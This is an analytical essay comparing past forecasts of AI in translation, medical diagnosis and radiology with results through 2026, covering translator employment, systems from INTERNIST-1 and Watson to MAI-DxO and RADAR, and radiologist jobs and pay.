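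Speech was the hardest material to translate in 2025, partly because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. For English to Estonian, the best system scored 71 on speech and 83 on news. Systems also had trouble with specialised terms, unusual spelling and grammatical gender. Everyday text is messier than a test set. Tencent's team found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of 5,000 translations by its previous model. The new model reduced the share with mistranslations by 43%, but many translations still need correction.

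### Time to edit

The Italian company Translated measures the quality of machine translation by "time to edit", the average number of seconds per word that its professional translators spend checking and correcting a machine's suggestion. In 2022 the company reported, based on more than two billion edits, that this average had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2 seconds. Professionals need about 1 second per word to check a translation by another professional, so Translated treats 1 second as parity with human translators. It expected machines to reach that level by the end of the decade.

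The date when time to edit reaches 1 second depends on how it falls. If it keeps falling by the same amount each year, 0.21 seconds (1.5 ÷ 7), it reaches 1 second around the beginning of 2027. If it falls by the same percentage each year, about 8%, it gets there around 2030 or 2031. Or the gap above 1 second might shrink by a fixed percentage each year, so that the average approaches 1 second but never reaches it. Seven years of data can't rule out any of these patterns, but the first can't continue for long, because time to edit would reach zero by about 2031.

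Besides the quality of the draft, editing time depends on how translators are paid and which texts they receive. Translators who earn a fixed amount per word have a reason to read quickly, and Popov and colleagues' linguists showed how many errors a quick reading misses. But if customers stop sending their easy texts to translators, average editing time will rise even as the machines improve.

Translated's date looks reasonable as a forecast of when machines will match human translators in tests, though given the WMT results it may be too late for some languages. It is not a good forecast of when machine translation can be used unsupervised. A wrong dose that a translator can correct in two seconds has almost no effect on the average editing time, but it stays uncorrected if the translation goes straight to the patient.

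### Fewer jobs or lower pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts translators, who work with writing, together with interpreters, who work with speech. In 2014 they held about 61,000 jobs, and the Bureau projected growth of 29% by 2024, to about 78,500. The actual number in 2024 was about 75,000, so employment grew by nearly a quarter, almost as much as projected, during the decade in which machine translation went from clumsy to competitive with professionals. An earlier projection, of 46% growth between 2012 and 2022, was far too high. The Bureau now projects growth of only about 2% from 2024 to 2034.

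Translators' employment might have grown faster without machine translation. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. They used Google searches to estimate how quickly people in each area took up Google Translate, and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where take-up was faster. Each additional percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translators' jobs. They estimate that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more of these jobs over the whole period.

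That is a large number for an occupation of about 75,000, and there are reasons to doubt its precision. Places where many people search for Google Translate may also differ in other ways, such as how many immigrants have recently arrived. Translators can also work from anywhere, so a company in Chicago that stops buying translations may reduce the income of a translator in New Mexico, and a comparison between areas would miss that loss. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size, and the effect is that fewer new jobs appeared, not that translators lost the jobs they had.

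The median annual wage for US interpreters and translators rose 29% between 2016 and 2024, from $46,120 to $59,440, but prices rose by about 31%, so pay fell slightly in real terms. The wage figures leave out the self-employed, and many translators are freelancers. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 of its members. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true proportions may be lower.

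An invented example shows how pay can fall while the number of translators does not. A freelancer translates 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word and earns $250. Her agency then starts sending her machine drafts to correct at 5 cents a word. She now corrects 4,000 words a day but earns only $200. The agency's cost per word has halved, so it can charge less. If its customers then order 60% more text, it needs as many translators as before, each earning 20% less. If they order the same amount, it needs about three translators for every five it had.

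Correcting a machine's draft was uneconomic in the 1960s, when ALPAC found that it took as long as translating from scratch. It now saves time because the drafts are better, and much of the saving goes to agencies and their customers. Job counts alone would not show most of the effect on translators. Freelancers who lose work often get fewer assignments or a lower rate, and someone who earns half as much as before may still be counted as a translator.

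### Courts, hospitals and novels

People still do some translation and interpreting because a mistake would be serious and somebody has to answer for it. Since 1978, US law has required federal courts to provide certified or otherwise qualified interpreters for defendants and witnesses who need them. A court interpreter takes an oath and can ask a witness to repeat an unclear answer, and lawyers can challenge the interpretation. In many countries, official documents such as birth certificates need a translation signed by a sworn translator. Better software doesn't remove these requirements, because they concern who is responsible for the translation.

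In medicine, the evidence on errors supports some caution. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong et al., 2019) found that Google Translate was accurate for 92% of sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese, but that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. Current models are much better, but a sheet of instructions contains many sentences, so even a small error rate per sentence can affect many patients. A 2024 US health department rule requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts.

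In literature, what counts as a good translation is partly a matter of taste. *More on AI Translation*, a post on the blog languagehat (2025), quotes an essay by Victoria Livingstone about an example from the literary translator Daniel Hahn. In a French novel, one character asks another, "T'es fatigué, toi?" The obvious English, "Are you tired?", is accurate but loses the sex of the person addressed and the informal "toi", which marks a change in a relationship that had been more formal. English has no simple equivalent, so the translator has to decide whether to convey the change somewhere else.

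WMT's 2025 results are weak evidence against this, although fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text. The English source was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. The annotators were also marking errors, and Kocmi and colleagues note that a translation can be free of errors without capturing the author's voice. Publishers can still decide that such a translation is good enough, because no law requires a human translator for a novel. Livingstone mentions a British company, GlobeScribe, that offers to translate fiction with AI for $100 a book.

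## Diagnosing patients: forecasts from 1970 to IBM's Watson, and results in 2025 and 2026

William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, published *Medicine and the Computer* in the New England Journal of Medicine in December 1970. Schwartz (1970) expected computers to have their main effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing" the physician's intellectual functions. He thought they would be a powerful extension of the physician's mind by 2000.

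Schwartz reviewed his own forecast in 1987 with Patil and Szolovits, two computer scientists from MIT. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), they conceded that hardly any programs were advising doctors. They kept the date of 2000 but no longer forecast that computers would replace anything. With continued research, they wrote, it still seemed possible that programs would "greatly assist the physician" by then, and very unlikely that they would do so much earlier.

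### How INTERNIST-1 scored a disease

Rule-based systems, which worked through chains of if-then statements, were one of two kinds of program that raised hopes in the 1970s. The best known was Stanford's MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. In a blinded test on ten meningitis cases in 1979, outside specialists found 65% of its prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for members of Stanford's faculty. MYCIN had matched the faculty in a test of this narrow task only nine years after Schwartz's forecast, but no hospital ever used it to treat patients.

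INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover most of internal medicine. It worked by comparing the patient with stored profiles of more than 500 diseases, although people often call it rule-based too. Each profile listed a disease's findings and gave each finding two numbers, for how strongly it suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease have it. A third number gave the finding's general importance, so a high fever counted for more than low back pain.

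A disease gained points for every finding it explained. It lost points for findings it should have caused but the patient didn't have, and for findings it left unexplained. Here is a simplified example, with invented weights, for a patient who has jaundice, fatigue and back pain but no severe abdominal pain:

| Finding | Hepatitis | Gallstone blocking the bile duct |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | +10 | +20 |
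| Fatigue | +4 | −2 (unexplained) |
| No severe abdominal pain | −1 (pain is uncommon) | −15 (pain is usual) |
| Back pain | −2 (unexplained) | −2 (unexplained) |
| Total | 11 | 1 |

If the leading disease was not far enough ahead, the program prompted the user for more findings. It compared two diseases only if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. After diagnosing hepatitis, it would set aside the jaundice and fatigue and start again with the back pain. This let it diagnose two diseases in one patient, which an earlier program of the same type did badly.

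Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), who built INTERNIST-1, tested it on 19 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published as teaching exercises. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in these cases, the program made 25, the doctors who had treated the patients made 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal made 35.

That was a respectable score, but a consultation took between 30 and 90 minutes, and the kinds of mistakes the program made worried doctors. According to Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, it did not account for how a disease develops over time, or how other diseases and earlier treatment change the way it appears. It also could not explain its conclusions to the doctor who would have to answer for them. Its developers turned it into an electronic reference work, Quick Medical Reference, which suggested possibilities for the doctor to consider.

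In 1994 Berner and colleagues tested that program and three others on 105 hard cases. Each program listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but most of its other suggestions were irrelevant. So programs that could help existed before 2000, as Schwartz had hoped, but they remained rare in practice. In 2024, 66% of US physicians told the American Medical Association that they used some form of AI, but only 12% used it for help with diagnosis. As a forecast of wide adoption, Schwartz's date was at least 24 years too early.

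### Watson and cancer treatment

In February 2011 Watson, an IBM program that answered questions by searching a large store of text and weighing the evidence for each possible answer, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The next day IBM announced that it would develop a medical version with Nuance, a speech-software company, and expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months, or by February 2013. IBM announced its first Watson products for health care that month, with other partners. It met the forecast as worded, but putting a product on sale is a low standard for a machine that was supposed to advise doctors.

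The best-known product, Watson for Oncology, used a cancer patient's details to sort possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. It did not diagnose patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped IBM train it.

The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began a separate Watson project in 2012, starting with leukaemia. By the time the project stopped in 2016, the hospital had spent $62.1 million on outside companies, including $39.2 million on IBM and $21.2 million on the consultants PwC, according to auditors from the University of Texas System. Doctors had never used the system to treat patients. The hospital had switched to a new electronic records system without connecting Watson to it, so Watson's information was out of date. The auditors mainly criticised how the hospital awarded and paid the contracts and gave no opinion on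 whether the technology worked, so the spending is better evidence of poor management than of bad medical advice.

Hospitals usually evaluated the advice of IBM's Watson for Oncology by measuring how often it agreed with their own doctors. It agreed in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases at Manipal Hospitals in India, 49% of colon cancer cases at a South Korean hospital, and about 33% of cases at a Danish hospital, which then stopped using it. Doctors can be wrong, and some of the disagreement came from differences in local guidelines and available drugs. But Watson had learned the preferences of one New York hospital, so its advice often didn't suit patients elsewhere.

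Watson had also learned from very few cases. Ross and Swetlitz (2018), two reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal IBM documents showing that doctors had trained it on invented patients, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. For one lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, Watson recommended a drug that carries a warning against use in such patients. Sloan Kettering said this was a test that involved no real patient. IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

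### Khosla's 80%

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invests in health technology, made the boldest forecast of the period. His December 2012 article in *Fortune* was titled "Technology will replace 80% of what doctors do". The title has no deadline. In a TechCrunch essay in January 2012, he had written that "eventually, we won't need the average doctor", but that the best 10% or 20% would be needed for at least two more decades to help improve the software, which suggests a horizon of 2032 or later.

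The percentage is as hard to score as the date. It could mean 80% of doctors' hours, of their decisions or of the kinds of task they do, and estimates differ even on how much of their time radiologists spend reading images. The forecast has not come true so far under any reasonable reading. The number of licensed physicians in the United States rose from about 878,000 in 2012 to 1,045,000 in 2022. Unsupervised use has barely started. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which doctors check an initial batch of prescription renewals, after which software renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

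### 304 cases, one question at a time

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on the same series of teaching cases that INTERNIST-1's developers had used, and published the results in *Science* in October 2026. The system diagnosed 83% of 304 cases correctly. General physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

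Medical AI has usually received all the symptoms and test results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains. In this test, both the doctors and the AI systems had to request the information they needed. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in an earlier version of the study. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the "gatekeeper" has the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that they were on the wrong track. Another model marks the final diagnosis and accepts it if any error is too small to change the treatment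 much.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, identified a reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. When the same model ran inside MAI-DxO, its questions included whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitiser, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

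### Why general models succeeded

Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model rather than the arrangement of five simulated doctors. In the 2025 version, o3 alone got 78.6% of cases right, at an average cost of $7,850 in tests. MAI-DxO raised accuracy to 81.9% and cut the cost to $4,735. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the arrangement. Sizov (2026), reporting on the *Science* paper for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that much of the later improvement also came from stronger general models, and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, neither of which is a specialised medical model.

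Schwartz and IBM had expected diagnostic ability to come from systems built for medicine, with knowledge supplied by medical experts. Supplying that knowledge was slow. INTERNIST-1 took about fifteen person-years, and each new disease needed numbers for all its findings. Nori and colleagues attribute the limited use of other early systems to the same problem, although some matched experts in narrow fields such as kidney disease. Even with perfect numbers, a list of disease profiles could not show what happens when a patient has two diseases and is halfway through treatment for one. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits wanted programs that reasoned about causes inside the body, but programs that did this in detail for every case were too slow on the computers of the 1980s.

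General language models get much of this knowledge from the textbooks, research papers and case reports in their training data. They can also read a doctor's untidy notes, whereas doctors using INTERNIST-1 had to enter each finding in the program's own vocabulary. Learning from existing text also made Bar-Hillel's argument about translation out of date, because nobody had to write by hand the encyclopedia he said a translation program would need.

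The models might have memorised published cases. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which had appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the others.

### What simulated cases leave out

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists diagnosed cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist, and they had to work alone without looking anything up. The later version allowed references, which explains some of the improvement in the doctors' score, but it still included no specialists or teams.

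A bigger gap is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the results don't measure how often the system raises false alarms. Suppose a machine that does very well on the journal's cases assesses 1,000 patients with persistent tiredness, 5 of whom have a rare, serious disease. If it detects 90% of those with the disease but also wrongly suspects it in 5% of the others, it will flag four or five sick patients and about 50 who don't have the disease, some of whom may then have an unnecessary biopsy.

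Tests on real patient records are closer to practice. In April 2026 researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center reported a test of an OpenAI reasoning model on actual emergency cases. In one case the model correctly suggested that lupus was causing a patient's symptoms, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Its diagnosis was right or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). But the model received only text, as The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* points out, and a clinician had already examined the patient and decided what to record.

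Patients also give less complete information than a gatekeeper. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 members of the British public written descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5%, partly because they left out important details, and did no better than people without the models. Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, but has not given a start date.

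### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In 2019 Penda tried a rule-based assistant, which greatly improved compliance with some national guidelines but covered only a few common conditions. Its successor, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o model at several points in a visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. AI Consult shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician can ignore, and red for a warning the clinician has to read before continuing.

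In early 2025 Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits, which implies diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it.

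The tool had little effect on how clinicians responded to its most serious concerns until Penda started coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it. The raters judged care from written notes, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

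A second trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, made patients' health its main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics for 14 days and counted treatment failures, as judged by experts. ReachMD reports that the failure rate was not significantly different with the tool (2.2%) and without it (2.0%), although the notes and treatment plans were better with it. Individual patients may still have benefited. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it.

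Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better regardless of what the clinician writes down, so a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. If the tool cut treatment failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 55,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more because each clinician treats many of the patients.

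## Reading X-rays and other scans: the 2016 forecast that radiologists would be outperformed

Reading scans looked easier to automate than diagnosing patients, because a scan is already a digital image and reading it doesn't require questioning anyone. In the autumn of 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a Toronto conference on machine learning and business that "people should stop training radiologists now". It was "just completely obvious", The New Republic quotes him as saying, "that within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". (Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers.) He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The five years ended in autumn 2021 and the ten in autumn 2026.

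### What Hinton forecast

Hinton's dates were for when software would read images better than radiologists do, which is a claim about a task. He also made a claim about the job when he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. His remark about training was advice. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, found the argument compelling at the time. He later pointed out that the forecast about images was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many things outside it.

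The advice also required a much longer forecast than Hinton gave. An American who entered medical school in 2016 would spend four years there, one in general medicine, four in radiology and one or two in a subspecialty. That student would start work in 2026 or 2027 and might retire around 2060. The student could infer very little about those years from how well software read scans in 2021.

Obermeyer and Emanuel (2016) made a similar forecast to Hinton's. In *Predicting the Future*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 2016, they wrote that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists". They expected machines to be more accurate than people "soon", in "years, not decades". They thought diagnosis in general would take longer, partly because the right answer is often unclear, whereas a tumour is either malignant or benign.

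Hinton has revised his forecast several times. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, or by 2033 to 2038. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He now expected AI and a radiologist together to interpret most images, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

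The correction fits the sentence about deep learning, which doesn't mention jobs. It fits the advice less well, because the advice made sense only if radiologists' work was mostly reading images. Hinton more or less admitted this in Big Technology's June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted entirely of interpreting scans.

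### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

The first apparent success came quickly. In November 2017 a Stanford team released CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. The team compared it with four radiologists on 420 images, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right, and recall is the share of pneumonia cases found. On the F1 score, which combines the two and has a maximum of 1, CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low because the standard was the opinion of the other radiologists, who often disagreed about pneumonia. The radiologists also had only a single frontal image and no information about the patient, unlike in their normal work.

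A better test came in the summer of 2021, a few months before Hinton's five years ended. Seah and colleagues, working with the Australian company Annalise.ai, trained a model to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays and compared it with 20 radiologists on about 2,600 cases. The model was significantly more accurate on 117 of the findings. The radiologists had to rate their confidence in every finding on a long list, which was unfamiliar to them and probably lowered their scores. Even so, for the most common kind of scan, the result was close to Hinton's forecast.

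### Why accuracy fell at other hospitals

These results came from fixed collections of images, and a model can do well on one collection for reasons that don't apply to the next. Zech and colleagues (2018), for example, trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gets an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The network's AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

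Part of the explanation is that about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, using clues such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH one a low score would have an AUC of about 0.86, but this method would not help with X-rays from Indiana.

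Developers could have caught such problems by testing at more hospitals, as Obermeyer and Emanuel had urged in 2016, but many didn't. Among models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one, Mousa writes. Makers of training sets also tend to leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses, the cases where radiologists most need help. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

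The best recent systems, which learn from many more scans, lose less accuracy on scans from outside hospitals. Stanford's Merlin, a model for abdominal CT, performed consistently on more than 44,000 outside scans, according to Yee's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*. RADAR, a Chinese system for the same kind of scan, had an average AUC of 0.913 at the hospital that helped develop it and about 0.895 at eight others.

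### General models and specialised models in 2025 and 2026

RADAR, published in *Science* in September 2026 by Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou, is the strongest evidence so far that software can read a whole region of the body. According to its dataset page, RADAR was trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations and the radiologists' reports on them. Alibaba's earlier cancer models had each taken two or three years because every new disease needed new cases and new labels, whereas RADAR learns directly from ordinary reports. It divides the scan into organs and matches each one with the sentences about it, so a small abnormality in the pancreas doesn't get lost among hundreds of images of the rest of the abdomen. To check for a finding, it compares the organ with a description of the finding and a description of its absence, and picks the closer match.

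RADAR covers 146 findings. In a comparison with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, it had higher average accuracy than 23 of them, and the other three, all senior, did better, according to Xinzhiyuan's Chinese news report *Hinton错了！* ("Hinton was wrong!", 2026).

Images have been harder for general-purpose models. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases, of which qualified radiologists diagnosed 83%, trainees 45%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro diagnosed 51%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* by CRASH Lab, which made the test.

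In 2026 the same group released a 200-case version that accounts for confidence. A confident correct answer earns ten points, a confident wrong one loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. Someone who answers every case with full confidence and gets 60% right therefore scores 400 out of 2,000, less than the 1,000 they would get by answering half the cases correctly with full confidence and saying "I don't know" to the rest. Radiologists scored 989 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less. Newer models have since come out and may well have closed the gap.

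Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading models 32 real cases chosen so that simple pattern-matching would fail, and concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". Radiologists make this mistake too, often enough to have a name for it, "satisfaction of search". But they are trained in habits that help them avoid it, such as checking the organs in a fixed order, and RADAR's designers copied roughly that approach.

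Obermeyer and Emanuel therefore got the order wrong for general models, which beat physicians on written cases while still trailing radiologists on images. The likely reason is that most scans are in private hospital archives, which limits the data available for training. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and nerve imaging studies from routine care. It outperformed the leading general models at diagnosing abnormalities and writing reports.

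Hinton didn't specify a type of scan, a test or a threshold, so whether his claim about reading scans was right depends on how one interprets "do better than radiologists".

| What the software has to read better | By autumn 2021 | By autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One finding on one kind of scan | True | True |
| Most findings on one kind of scan | True for chest X-rays, in one company-backed study | True for chest X-rays, and for abdominal CT against most radiologists |
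| Whatever scans a radiologist receives | False | False |

Hinton was talking about a whole profession, so the last row is the natural reading of his forecast. On that reading, he predicted too much. His main date was at least five years too early, and his ten-year fallback has just failed as well. But the forecast was much better than its reputation suggests, because a 2016 forecast that deep learning would not beat radiologists at anything important for decades would have been further off.

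### Scans that no radiologist checks

Very little of this software works unsupervised. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist if it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists had judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the software correctly held back 99.1% of these for a radiologist. The hospitals' own radiologists had mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%, though many of those they left out were minor. Being this safe required so much caution that the software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. That was about 8% of the total, so a hospital that adopted it would still need radiologists to read the rest.

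Other permissions are just as narrow. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that tuberculosis programmes could use software instead of human readers to screen chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, with a further test to confirm the disease. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the German company Vara got European certification in September 2026 for software that writes reports on normal breast-screening examinations.

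American radiologists mostly use AI as an assistant. By the end of 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised roughly 1,000 AI devices for radiology, about three-quarters of all the AI medical devices on its list, and it has added more since. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent example, a tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays for a doctor to check. Software that drafts the whole report is at an earlier stage. Aidoc has tested its version, First Read, on more than 20,000 cases, but it is still investigational, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

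The number of hospitals using these devices is harder to find. One supplier, RapidAI, says more than 2,500 hospitals are on its platform, according to Imaging Technology News' *AZ Med X-ray AI Applications Now Available on RapidAI's Enterprise Platform* (2026), but this is the company's own figure, and some of those hospitals may use the platform only for stroke patients. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*.

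### More radiologists, and better paid

The claim about the job was wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports, citing the economist Christoph Herpfer, that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay rose from about $350,000 in 2015 to $571,000 in 2025, with a 9% increase in the last year alone. Prices have risen by only about a third since 2015. In May 2026 one recruitment site listed 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

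People often cite the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, which had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, an increase of 55%. It also uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* explains that one of them measures the volume of a patient's kidneys, which someone used to do by hand. The Mayo Clinic shows that a hospital can adopt a lot of AI and still hire radiologists. But its radiology staff grew more than five times as fast as the profession, so it is a poor guide to the country as a whole.

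The shortage of radiologists also doesn't prove that AI creates work for them. Training takes about a decade and the number of training places changes slowly, so pay rises when demand grows. Hinton's remarks may have added a little to the shortage, since the trainee writing in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. It would have been bad for patients if too many people had followed his advice, and those who ignored it have done very well so far.

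Obermeyer and Emanuel's forecast is harder to score, because "displace much of the work" could mean that software does the work or only that it helps. If "years, not decades" means less than twenty years, the forecast's deadline is 2036.

### Why better reading has not meant fewer radiologists

A radiologist reading a chest CT has to notice anything that might matter, but most products look for one finding on one kind of scan. Mousa writes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of products but only a minority of scans. A hospital could run many tools at once, but the false alarms would add up. If 20 tools each had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a normal scan, the chance of no false alarms would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Radiologists would have to rule out at least one false alarm on nearly two-thirds of normal scans. Langlotz makes this complaint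 about detection tools in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), and says they can slow radiologists down. Broad systems like RADAR may solve this problem, but they are new.

Reading scans also takes up only part of a radiologist's day, about 36% for the hospital radiologists in the Vancouver study. But some radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. Jeff Chang, who co-founded an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in each night shift. Hinton's former student had this kind of job, which is much more exposed to automation than the average radiologist's.

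Malpractice insurance and public payment rules also discourage hospitals from replacing radiologists with software. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. A careless radiologist exposes an insurer to a few claims, but a fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Mousa quotes a standard insurance contract that covers only "interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, also pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading. A hospital that let software sign its reports would save on salaries but lose this income and its insurance cover.

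The last reason is demand. In his 2026 interview Hinton put it first among his mistakes. Health care is "elastic", he said, so when AI makes it cheaper to read scans, doctors order more of them. In RADAR's test, radiologists who used it read scans about 30% faster. Here is what that might do to an invented department where ten radiologists work eight hours a day, and where the other work, such as supervising scans and advising doctors, grows in line with the number of scans:

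| | Without AI | With AI, same number of scans | With AI, 13% more scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans a day | 200 | 200 | 226 |
| Hours spent reading | 30 | 21 | 23.7 |
| Hours of other work | 50 | 50 | 56.5 |
| Radiologists needed | 10 | 8.9 | 10 |

The department could lose one radiologist, but it would need to refill the post if scans increased by 13%, and hire more radiologists if they increased further. If the other work stayed at 50 hours regardless of scan volume, scans would have to increase by 43% before the post needed refilling. The real figure is probably between the two. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which is within this range.

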